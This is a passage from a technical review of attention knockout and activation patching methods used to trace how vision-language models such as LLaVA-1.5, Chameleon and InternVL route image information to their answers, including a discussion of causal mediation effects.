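The right window size also depends on the model's depth. Nine layers are 19% of GPT-2 but 28% of the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which adapts the method to a different architecture, recommends smaller windows for small models, where nine layers can be 37.5% of the total. Window size does not always matter much, however. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) uses a window of three layers and reports the same overall pattern for other sizes.

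Some studies do not use a window. Salazar and colleagues block a connection in every layer, which tests whether the model can do without it but does not show at which layers it matters. Kaduri and colleagues block a connection from a given layer onward and vary the starting layer. Their curves show the depth after which the model no longer needs the connection. The curves do not show that the earlier layers are necessary, because the model might be able to collect the same information later if those layers were blocked. Neo and colleagues block connections both in windows of about ten layers and in all layers at once.

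### Which connections to cut

Blocking one token's attention to an object does not stop other tokens from passing on information about it. In the prompt that ends with "It is a", if only "a" is blocked from attending to the suitcase tokens, "It" and "is" can still attend to them and pass the information to "a". When the model writes a whole description, the researcher also has to block every generated token, because any unblocked one can attend to the suitcase tokens directly.

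Special tokens are a particular risk because they rarely fit the categories "image" and "question". Salazar and colleagues suggest that leaving special tokens unblocked is one reason some of their knockouts had little effect. In Chameleon, blocking the end-of-image marker alone does more damage than blocking all the image tokens, so the result can depend on whether a researcher counts the marker as part of the image.

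Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token of the prompt usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whichever word stood there. In their sentences, the first token was often part of the subject. When they repeated the experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two transfers still occurred in the same order, but much of their apparent size had come from blocking the first position.

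Blocking a broad set of connections can also hide how few of them matter. When Geva and colleagues blocked all subject tokens except the last one, GPT-2's prediction usually remained intact. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50–100% when they left a different subject token open instead.

Most studies block all heads in a layer, which is the safest way to close a route. Blocking selected heads shows which of them read the information, but testing every head separately is slow: the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024, and each needs its own run for each word. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, estimate the effect instead. For a head that gives weight $A_j$ to token $j$, they compute:

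$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j\in S} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j\in S} A_j}$$

Here $G_j$ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to the weight $A_j$, and $\bar{G}$ is the average gradient over all tokens, weighted by attention. Subtracting $\bar{G}$ and dividing by the remaining weight account for the rescaling. The score is what the model would assign to the word if it stopped right after that layer, so the estimate leaves out how later layers respond.

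### How to score the answer

Geva et al. and Zhang et al. measure the relative change in the probability of the original answer, $100\,(p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{intact}})/p_{\text{intact}}$. *Map the Flow* (2025) uses the same measure for models that process video. It picks up small effects but does not show whether the answer changed. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and one from 0.30 to 0.20 both count as −33%, but the model still answers "suitcase" at 0.60 and may well give a different answer at 0.20.

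Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes, so it can miss a large drop in confidence. It also depends on which answers are compared. For open questions, Salazar and colleagues compare only the words on a list of valid answers. If the model ranks an unlisted word first after knockout, it still counts as correct as long as the right answer ranks highest among the listed words.

For whole descriptions, Kaduri and colleagues have another language model list the objects in the original and the new text and match them. From the number of shared objects (TP), newly invented ones (FP) and missing ones (FN), they compute an overlap score:

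$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The score reaches only about 0.8 even where the knockout has little effect, which the paper attributes mainly to ambiguity in identifying objects. A score of 0.4 is therefore about half the attainable maximum. The reference is the model's own earlier description, so an object hallucinated both times counts as a success.

The choice of questions also biases the results. Most studies use only questions that the intact model answers correctly. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, explains that the effect of a knockout is hard to interpret if the answer was already wrong. But as with the filtered questions in token ablation, a random disturbance can then only lower accuracy. *Back to the Question* (2026) instead takes questions that a model gets wrong because of distracting images and counts how many errors a knockout repairs,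 so a random disturbance can only add apparent repairs. If a study keeps both kinds of questions, errors in the two directions partly cancel. Salazar and colleagues apparently kept both in their knockouts, since some of their accuracies rise.

### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

If a knockout leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not use the blocked connection, or it may have switched to a backup route. The information may also have passed before the first blocked layer. Geva and colleagues call this "information leakage" and name it as a limitation of their method. They point out that if blocking a connection lowers the answer's probability, that connection matters even if some information got through earlier.

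The score may also be too coarse to show a real effect, or the question may be answerable without the image. A knockout in all layers rules out leakage along the blocked connections, and a probability measure makes a small effect easier to detect, but neither rules out that information travels by another route.

### Telling lost information from damage

A collapse is ambiguous too, because some of it may have nothing to do with the information under study. Geva and colleagues found larger drops with wider windows and say this is expected, because blocking more connections prevents the model from processing its input properly.

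Research on attention sinks shows how severe such damage can be. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who let a language model attend only to recent text. The model worked until the first few tokens fell outside that range, when its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by orders of magnitude. Letting the model also attend to the first four tokens restored its performance.

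Researchers disagree about what sinks are for. Some think heads attend to them when no other token is relevant, while others think the model stores information there for later use. If the second view is right, blocking a sink could remove information as well as disrupt the heads. However, the causal mask lets the very first token attend only to itself, so if that token comes before the image, its hidden state is the same for every photo and question. Blocking it therefore cannot remove any information about the suitcase.

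Geva and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With all positions open, the eventual answer was the top word in the attention output of at least one GPT-2 layer for 68% of the sentences, compared with 0% when only the first position was open. The first token evidently did not supply the answer, although blocking it made the answer much less likely. Researchers tracing information should therefore leave the first position open in every condition.

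For other tokens, the usual control is to block different connections and compare the effects. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks connections of other kinds in the same layers, on the grounds that a knockout changes the computation and not the input. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) examines heads that link an identity to an associated item. It blocks that link and, for comparison, the link between the item and an identity not associated with it. If the heads are specific to the association, only the first knockout should weaken the association.

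Knocking out random sets of connections gives a baseline for judging how unusual an effect is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a route of four attention connections, which accounted for about two thirds of an effect, with 1,000 random sets of four. Even among random sets that matched its connection types and destinations, the route ranked at the 99th percentile, and the median set removed 9% of the effect. At least one random set removed more of the effect than the route did, so the comparison supports the claim that the route is unusually important, but not that it is the most important.

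The control should also affect the same layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) switches off whole attention heads in a text-only model and, for each layer, picks an equal number of other heads as a control. When the heads being studied made up 60% of a layer, too few others were left, so the two sets had to overlap. The problem is worse with image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 processes 576 image tokens, often with only a few dozen text tokens, so a researcher who blocks the whole image cannot find an equal number of other connections to block.

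Removing the same amount of attention weight in both cases would avoid this. In the example above, the image tokens have a weight of 0.15. Subtracting about 0.29 from the first token's attention score, instead of setting it to minus infinity, lowers that token's weight by 0.15 before rescaling. The weight on the query tokens then rises from 0.25 to 0.29, as it does in the image knockout, but the model can still read the image. If the answer is preserved under this change but lost under the image knockout, the larger weight on the query tokens did not cause the loss.

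Another control is to keep the photo and the blocked connections but ask a question that doesn't require the image, such as the capital of France. If blocking removed only the model's access to information about the suitcase, the model should still answer "Paris". This control works only for connections that start at the image tokens, since blocking those from the query tokens would also remove the question about France.

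A model's wrong answers after knockout help show whether it has lost only the image or has been damaged more broadly. If it has lost only the image, it should do about as well as it does when given no image, which was 26% on Salazar and colleagues' questions about spatial relations in natural images. Far lower accuracy, or text that no longer makes sense, points to damage. Kaduri and colleagues report that when they blocked the query tokens from reading the image, the model could no longer produce meaningful responses, and the overlap score fell to zero. A fluent description of the wrong scene could also have scored zero, but it would have been much better evidence that the model had lost only the visual information.

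## What attention knockout found about the route from image to answer

Knockout studies have found evidence for both the direct and the text-mediated pathway. Neo and colleagues concluded that the last token of LLaVA-1.5 gets information about an object from the object's own tokens. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 first moves visual information into the query tokens. Other studies found a mixture of the two pathways, or a single marker that carries most of the information. The studies differ in their tasks and in the connections they blocked, and some researchers drew stronger conclusions than their results support.

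### Cutting the last token off from the image

Neo and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to different sets of image tokens, using their 100 hand-made questions and replies that began "It is a". The table shows how much of LLaVA-1.5's original accuracy remained in each case.

| Image tokens blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
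| Object | 100% | 100% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 100% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 89% | 67% |
| Object and two rings of neighbors | 100% | 100% | 91% | 80% | 91% | 68% |
| Everything except the object and adjacent tokens | 88% | 100% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 82% |

Blocking the object's tokens in a single window of layers caused the largest losses in layers 15–24. Neo and colleagues infer that the last token extracts information directly from the object's tokens at about that depth. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because blocking the rest of the image in the same layers caused a loss of only 4%. A second model, LLaVA-Phi-3, showed much the same pattern with a sliding window of ten layers.

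But the direct pathway cannot be the only one. When Neo and colleagues overwrote the object and its adjacent tokens at the input, the model kept 13% of its correct answers to these questions. When they blocked only the last token from attending to those tokens, in every layer, it kept 67%. So for at least 54% of the questions, the model needed the object's tokens but did not need the last token to attend to them. For those questions, the information must have passed through other tokens, such as the query tokens or the words "It" and "is". Neo and colleagues did not block those tokens from attending to the object, so their experiment shows that the direct pathway contributes to some answers, but not that it is the main route.

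The 12% loss from blocking the rest of the image in layers 1–10 is harder to interpret. It must involve at least one of the first four layers, since blocking layers 5–14 had no effect. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model takes in context from the wider image at this stage. Alternatively, the loss may occur because this knockout blocks almost the whole image, which would disturb the last token's attention most in layers where it normally attends heavily to the image.

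Zhang and colleagues found less evidence of a direct pathway. They selected about 5,500 questions from GQA, a collection of questions about real photos, and worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. The questions belong to six types:

| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed |
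| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | Right |
| Compare attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color |
| Combine objects logically | Are there either women or men that are running? | No |
| Name a position | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left |

Blocking the last token from attending to any of the image, nine layers at a time, hardly changed the probability of the right answer, with a slight drop only for questions about an object's position. Three of the six question types include the right answer as an option, so the last token could copy it from the question once the model has worked out which option is correct. A nine-layer window also leaves 31 layers in which the last token can still attend to the image. The small effect therefore shows that no single window is essential, but not that the model can do without the connection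 altogether.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, did block this connection in all layers at once. They studied safety judgments that depend on both an image and a request. In 60 pairs of images, the request stays the same but a small edit to the image makes the request unsafe, for example by turning a traffic light red or putting a detergent pod on a child's saucer. In another 57 pairs, the image stays the same but one word of the request changes, as in "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" at the edge of a cliff. The model has to answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if not.

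Let $z$ be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measure how much of the difference between the safe input $s$ and the unsafe input $u$ is left after a knockout:

$$\text{remaining gap} = \frac{\tilde{z}^{\,s} - \tilde{z}^{\,u}}{z^{s} - z^{u}}$$

The tilde marks the scores with the connection blocked. A value of 1 means the model did not need the connection. Because both inputs undergo the same knockout, any shift toward "Yes" or "No" that affects them equally cancels out. Damage that makes the two answers more alike would still lower the value.

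Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to any image token in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. At least 92% of the gap remained, whether they blocked attention in one window of layers at a time or in all layers at once. They contrast this with Neo and colleagues' result for naming objects. Their finding is the clearest evidence so far that a model can do a visual task without the direct pathway. But it comes from few examples, because they analyzed only the image pairs that each model judged correctly, which were 28, 15 and 23 of the 60, respectively.

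### Cutting the query tokens off from the image

Blocking the query tokens from attending to the image did more damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, as expected if visual information reaches the last token through the query tokens. The probability of the right answer fell by about 60% on average when they centered the nine-layer window on one of the earliest layers, roughly 0 to 4. There was a second drop, of about 21%, when they centered it around layer 10. This second drop was smaller for the questions that compare attributes or combine objects logically.

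Zhang and colleagues separated the patches containing the objects mentioned in the question from all other patches to find out what information the query tokens receive from the image at each depth. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the early drop, while blocking the object patches accounted for most of the later drop. They infer that the query tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then details about the relevant objects.

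The evidence for the later stage is stronger. Around layer 10, blocking the object patches did more damage than blocking all the other patches, although the other patches probably cover more of most photos. If the number of blocked connections caused the damage, blocking the other patches should have done more.

In the earliest layers, by contrast, blocking the larger set of patches caused a larger drop, so the number of blocked connections could be part of the explanation. Kaduri and colleagues found that the words InternVL2 generates attend to the image mostly in about the first six layers. If LLaVA's query tokens do the same, a knockout there changes their hidden states a lot, whatever the image contains. Leaving out the few patches with unusually large vectors did not change Zhang and colleagues' results, so the early drop is less likely to come from blocking register tokens. But they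 report that the other patches mattered less at this stage in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, so the size of the early drop depends on the model even within one family.

When Zhang and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the question tokens in the middle layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to about 30% for questions about choosing an attribute and by less than 20% for the other types. These drops are surprisingly small, given that the knockout blocks both the question and any visual information in its tokens. The last token may receive this information over more than nine layers, or get some of it from the tokens between the question and the answer, such as the word "Assistant".

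Zhang and colleagues also converted the last token's hidden state after each layer into word probabilities, which the model normally does only after the final layer. The probability of the right answer rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model, just after information about the objects had reached the query tokens. This order fits the proposed route. The answer first appeared in lower case, and later layers capitalized it, for example changing "left" to "Left".

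Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found a similar sequence for safety judgments. They used windows of about an eighth of each model's layers (eight layers in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, four in InternVL3-8B and six in Gemma-3-12B). In the table, "Text" means everything between the evidence and the last token, and each range spans the results from all three models.

| Connection blocked | Gap remaining, edited image | Gap remaining, changed word |
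|---|---|---|
| Last token to the evidence | At least 92% | At least 92% |
| Text to the evidence | 24–56% | 55–70% |
| Last token to the text | 32–73% | 18–51% |

The evidence here is the whole image for the edited images and the word itself for the changed words. The last token depends most on the text around layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, and at a similar relative depth or somewhat earlier in the other two models. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, blocking the last token from the text also removes the request, so this row alone would only weakly support the claim that the text carries the visual information. The row above it supports the claim more strongly, because the model lost about half of the gap or more when the text could not attend to the image, even though the last token could still attend to it directly.

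Blocking a connection can have little effect even if that connection can carry information. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the changed word alone, almost nothing changed. But when they blocked it from attending to both the text and the changed word, only 12–20% of the gap remained, compared with 18–51% for the text alone. The direct connection to the word can evidently carry some of the information when the text is unavailable. They report this double knockout only for the changed words, so it remains open whether the direct connection to the image can also serve as a backup.

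The same order appeared in two newer models. The last token depended most on the text in layers 16–19 of 30 in Gemma-4-26B, and in layers 24–30 of 52 in Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model from Meta.

### When information leaves the object's tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a broader knockout to compare naming objects with locating them. They blocked attention to the object's tokens in groups of four layers. Their paper is inconsistent about which tokens could no longer attend to the object. The main figure's caption mentions the image tokens, but the method description and an appendix caption mention all tokens after the image. The second version is almost certainly right, since the stated aim was to remove any information the model extracts from the object in those layers. Blocking only the image tokens would still have let the question and answer tokens attend to the object.

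In the two LLaVA-1.5 models, the knockout reduced performance mainly when applied to the early to middle layers. In InternVL-3.5, the largest drop came from the middle to later layers. Blocking one layer at a time had less effect than blocking a group, particularly for naming, which suggests that the model gathers information about an object over several layers.

This design cuts both pathways at once, because neither the query tokens nor the last token can attend to the object. It therefore shows when the information leaves the object's tokens but not where it goes. When Neo and colleagues blocked only the last token in LLaVA-1.5, they found no effect in layers 1–10 and little in layers 11–20. The losses that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found in the earlier layers therefore probably come from cutting off other tokens, most likely those of the question. The comparison is rough because Schaumlöffel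 and colleagues asked for a list of objects or the coordinates of a box, while Neo and colleagues asked for a single word.

Both tasks depended on some of the same early layers, and locating an object also depended on later layers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first identifies the object and then locates it. The result fits that reading, but a box requires several numbers, and the model can attend to the object again for each of them. Localization could therefore be sensitive to the knockout in later layers even if it did not depend on identification.

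### Describing a whole image

Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 randomly chosen COCO photos. When they blocked the generated words from attending to the image in all layers, the descriptions still had an average overlap score of 0.4 with the originals. When they blocked the query tokens instead, the score was 0.

The practical maximum for this score is only about 0.8, partly because small omissions lower it quickly. In one example, the original description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon. The new one omitted only the spoon and scored 0.8. The language model that compares the texts also counts objects inconsistently, finding six in one photo's original description when comparing it with one altered version and seven when comparing it with another. Human raters' judgments of whether a text mentioned a given object matched the model's in 95.7% of cases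 and each other's in 92.2%, so some disagreement seems unavoidable.

When the generated words had no direct access to the image, the descriptions kept the main subject but lost details. One still mentioned a black cat sitting in a white sink but left out the faucet and the toothpaste. Another described a marine in a white cap as a person in a black cap and omitted his phone and water bottle. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the query tokens hold a compressed overview of the image, and that the generated words get finer details directly from the image tokens.

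To find the source of these details, the researchers plotted attention for 231 objects that had disappeared from the descriptions under knockout. In the intact model's middle layers, in up to about 73% of cases, the words for an object attended most strongly to a point on the object or within one token of it. These are only attention weights, but together with the loss of the same objects under knockout, they make direct retrieval quite plausible.

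The meaning of the score of 0 is less clear. The paper shows three of the resulting texts. Two are short, grammatical refusals saying that the model has no access to images or cannot describe them, and the third keeps repeating "I'm sorry". One would expect such refusals from a working model that received no image, but the repetition looks more like general damage.

The design of the experiment may explain the refusals. Kaduri and colleagues divide the sequence into image tokens, query tokens and generated tokens, so the last token of the prompt apparently counts as a query token. If it does, the model chooses the first word of its reply without any visual information. It starts with "I'm sorry", and later tokens continue the refusal even though they can attend to the image.

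On this reading, the knockout did remove information, and the score of 0 is not simply a result of damage. But the score is weak evidence of how much information the generated words could have drawn from the image tokens, because the model never began a description. A simple test would be to start the reply with "The image shows a", much as Neo and colleagues did with "It is a", and see whether the model can continue.

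Another experiment suggests that the query tokens do not hold much information about the image. The model first processed a photo with a request to describe it, then had to answer yes/no questions using only the stored states of that request. It averaged 61% accuracy over ten kinds of questions, compared with 85% with the full image and 50% for guessing. It did best on recognizing scenes (74%) and was close to chance on whether an object was present (57%), colors (47%) and counting (47%). The average rose to 81% when the model could also use the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention. The tokens of a specific question might well contain more of the relevant information than those of a general request.

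Kaduri and colleagues also varied the layers. Blocking access to the image after layer 40 barely changed the score, which was most sensitive to moving the starting point between layers 20 and 40. They then allowed access to the image only in layers 20–40, about a quarter of the layers. The scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, practically the ceiling, even when the restriction applied to both the query tokens and the generated words. This is evidence against the idea that an early pass over the image is generally necessary, but it does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, who used a different model and task. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the important layers were 4–20, about half of the model.

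### Information that passes through a relay

The studies so far treat the image tokens as one group and the text tokens as another. But information could also collect in a few tokens at the end of the image before passing to the text tokens. Neo and colleagues tested one version of this idea after Basu and colleagues suggested that LLaVA gathers visual information in late image tokens. They blocked the last row of image tokens from attending to all the other image tokens. If the model relied on a summary of the photo collected in that row, accuracy should have fallen. It stayed at 100% of its original value, whether they blocked attention in any single window of layers or in all layers at once.

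LLaVA-1.5 therefore does not need such a summary to name an object. But the knockout acts only inside the language model, so it cannot remove information about the rest of the photo that the image encoder has already put into the last row. Basu and colleagues also studied a different kind of question, so their suggestion may still hold for other tasks.

Some models do have a relay. Serra and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on images and text with models built on a finished language model. In all of them, an end-of-image marker follows the image tokens. The researchers blocked all text after the image from attending either to this marker or to the image tokens. The first three columns of scores are for answers to questions (VQAv2) and captions on two collections of photos (COCO and Flickr30k). The ImageNet score measures whether photos of the same kind of animal lead to similar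 outputs.

| Model | Text blocked from | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | Image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
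| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image marker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | Image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In seven of the eight comparisons for Chameleon and Emu3, blocking the single marker does more damage than blocking all the image tokens. This is possible because Serra and colleagues define the image tokens as those before the marker, so the marker stays available to the text when they block the image. The marker can also still attend to the image tokens, because the knockout applies only to the text after the marker. Visual information therefore still flows from the image tokens through the marker to the text.

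When the marker is blocked in Emu3, the text can still attend to more than a thousand image tokens, but gets much less information from them. In Chameleon, the image tokens represent the class of the pictured animal fairly well in the early layers and gradually lose this information after about layer 10, while the marker retains it. The difference is clearest on ImageNet, where Chameleon-7B scores as well without access to the image tokens as with it, but fails almost completely without access to the marker.

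The marker attracts a lot of attention, so blocking it could also disrupt the model the way blocking an attention sink does. This is unlikely to be the main cause. In the larger Chameleon-34B, the first and last image tokens also receive much of the text's attention, yet blocking either one lowered question and caption scores by at most 0.03. Blocking the marker reduced both caption scores to 0.01.

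Emu3 depends on its marker less than Chameleon does. In the table, blocking the marker lowers Emu3's performance by 16% on VQAv2, 31% on ImageNet and about half on captioning, although Serra and colleagues describe the loss as roughly half across tasks. On VQAv2, blocking the image tokens does more damage than blocking the marker, possibly because questions about a particular part of a photo require details that do not fit into a single vector. These results come from a version of Emu3 that Serra and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, because the released versions specialized in either generating or understanding images.

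LLaVA-OneVision shows the opposite pattern. Blocking the marker hardly matters, and blocking the image tokens brings every score close to zero. Part of this drop probably occurs because the knockout damages the model's ability to answer at all, since a model that cannot see the photo should still get some VQAv2 questions right by guessing, especially yes/no questions. Of the other models in the study, Pixtral and VILA-U still score 0.37 and 0.39 under the same knockout, while Janus scores 0.00, as LLaVA-OneVision does. Near-zero caption scores are expected, because a caption written without seeing the photo would normally be wrong. The knockout also blocks the query tokens and the last token together, so it cannot distinguish the direct pathway from the text-mediated one.

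Serra and colleagues suggest that a relay develops because the model has to generate images as well as text, learns both from scratch, and uses an image encoder that captures local features rather than meaning. Generating images is not enough by itself, since Janus and VILA-U also do so but do not rely on their markers. The architecture does not require the relay either. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples with the marker blocked, the models learned to get the information from other tokens and came close to their original scores.

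### The inferred routes side by side

The arrows in the table point from the tokens that hold the information to the tokens that the knockout blocked from attending to them.

| Study | Task | Model | Connections cut | Inferred route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Naming an object | LLaVA-1.5 | Object → last token; rest of image → last token; other image tokens → last row | Direct, in the middle to late layers |
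| Zhang and colleagues | Six types of questions about photos | LLaVA-1.5-13B and three related models | Image → query tokens; image → last token; query tokens → last token | Text-mediated, with two stages of transfer from the image to the question |
| Kaduri and colleagues | Describing a photo | InternVL2-76B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image → query tokens; image → generated words | Both: query tokens for the overview, image tokens for details |
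| Serra and colleagues | Questions, captions and animal classes | Chameleon, Emu3 | End-of-image marker → text; image → text | Mainly through the marker |
| Serra and colleagues | The same | LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus, VILA-U | The same | From many image tokens to the text, by either pathway |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Naming and locating objects | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL-3.5 | Object → all tokens after the image | Identification first, then location; the design does not separate the pathways |
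| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | Judging whether a request is safe | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Evidence → text; text → last token; evidence → last token | Text-mediated |

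## Direct and indirect effects, and how activation patching estimates them

Attention knockout shows whether a model can answer without a connection, but not how much of a photo's influence on the answer passes through a given attention head or group of tokens. Researchers measure that with causal mediation analysis. The method comes from fields such as epidemiology, where a treatment may work directly or through something else that it changes.

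### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

Let $x$ stand for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment. A patient takes the amount $m(x)$ of aspirin with the drug and $m(x^*)$ without it, and $Y(x, m)$ is the patient's recovery under treatment $x$ and aspirin amount $m$. With $E$ as the average over patients, the total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are:

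$$\begin{aligned}
TE &= E\left[\,Y(x, m(x)) - Y(x^*, m(x^*))\,\right]\\
NDE &= E\left[\,Y(x, m(x^*)) - Y(x^*, m(x^*))\,\right]\\
NIE &= E\left[\,Y(x^*, m(x)) - Y(x^*, m(x^*))\,\right]
\end{aligned}$$

For the direct effect, patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would without the drug. For the indirect effect, they go without the drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each patient keeps their own aspirin level, whereas a *controlled* direct effect fixes the same level for everyone. The "remaining gap" that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues measured is close to a controlled direct effect divided by the total effect, because they apply the same knockout to both inputs.

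The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug cures this patient, but its direct effect is zero, because it does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero. The relation that always holds involves the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment:

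$$TE(x^* \to x) = NIE(x^* \to x) - NDE(x \to x^*)$$

In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the formula becomes a simple sum. This simplification does not generally hold for neural networks, which are nonlinear.

In medicine, these effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same input repeatedly and set any internal value.

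### Gender bias in GPT-2 and GLIP

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated single neurons and attention heads as mediators. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. They measured a neuron's direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". They measured its indirect effect by keeping "nurse" and giving the neuron its value for "man".

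In GPT-2-small, the separate indirect effects of the neurons summed to 4.0, while changing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues infer that the neurons amplify one another. But their measure is a ratio of probabilities, so contributions that add in the model's scores are multiplied in the ratio. If ten neurons each raised the ratio by 57%, their separate effects would sum to 5.7, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 91. Much of the gap could therefore come from the measure, although Vig and colleagues report that their results are robust to the choice of measure.

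For attention heads, which were tested on other sentences, the separate effects summed to within about 11% of the joint effect. The direct and indirect effects also nearly summed to the total effect. The total effect in GPT-2-small was only 0.25 here, and adding or multiplying changes that small gives nearly the same result.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, measured direct and indirect effects in GLIP, a vision-language model that outputs boxes around the objects listed in a text prompt instead of generating text. For each kind of object, they took the absolute difference between how often GLIP wrongly reports it in photos of men and in photos of women. The bias score is the sum of these differences. It was 1.434 on COCO, compared with 0.278 and 0.359 for random splits of the men-only and women-only photos.

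Masking the person's pixels lowered the score to 0.967, a total effect of 0.467. Replacing "man" or "woman" in the text with "person" lowered it to 1.212. To divide up the effect of masking, Weng and colleagues used the attention heads of the image encoder as the mediator:

- For the direct effect, they masked the person but kept the heads in their state for the original photo.
- For the indirect effect, they kept the original photo but put the heads in their state for the masked one.

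As Weng and colleagues included heads from more layers, the indirect effect grew and the direct effect shrank. The image encoder's indirect effect reached about 53% of the total effect of masking. The fusion module, which combines image and text, had an indirect effect of 0.260, or 56% of the total. These shares add up to more than 100%, probably because image information passes through the encoder and then the fusion module, so some of the effect is counted twice. The figures do not support their conclusion that the image encoder contributes more than the fusion module. On a second collection of photos, the fusion module's share was about 83%.

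Intervening on the image and text encoders together reduced bias by more than either intervention alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions. Masking removes the whole person, not only their gender, so some of the effect may come from losing a cue that any person would provide. For instance, GLIP may be more likely to detect a handbag near a person of any gender.

### Copying a state from one run into another

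Activation patching estimates an indirect effect. In the suitcase example, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean photo and save the state of the chosen component, such as a hidden state or the output of an attention head.
2. Run the model on a corrupted photo, for example one without the suitcase, and record the probability of "suitcase".
3. Run the corrupted photo again, but overwrite the component's state with the saved one. The later layers compute their results from the new state as usual.
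4. Compare the probability of "suitcase" in the three runs.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the first activation patching tool for a vision-language model. They asked BLIP questions such as "What is the color of the animal?" and corrupted the image's vectors with noise. They then copied hidden states from a clean run into the corrupted run, one layer and token at a time. The result depends on how the researcher corrupts the image.

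If $x$ is the clean photo and $x^*$ the corrupted one, step 3 produces $Y(x^*, m(x))$. Subtracting the result of the corrupted run gives Pearl's natural indirect effect. The researcher can also patch in the other direction, inserting the corrupted state into the clean run and measuring how much of the answer's probability is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions denoising and noising:

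| Direction | Run that receives the state | Effect measured | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring (denoising) | Corrupted | $Y(x^*, m(x)) - Y(x^*, m(x^*))$ | Is the state sufficient to bring the answer back? |
| Inserting (noising) | Clean | $Y(x, m(x)) - Y(x, m(x^*))$ | Is the state necessary to keep the answer? |

Papers name these effects inconsistently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) departs from Pearl's convention by calling the inserting effect the "natural indirect effect" and the restoring effect the "pure indirect effect". Two studies that report a natural indirect effect may therefore have measured different quantities.

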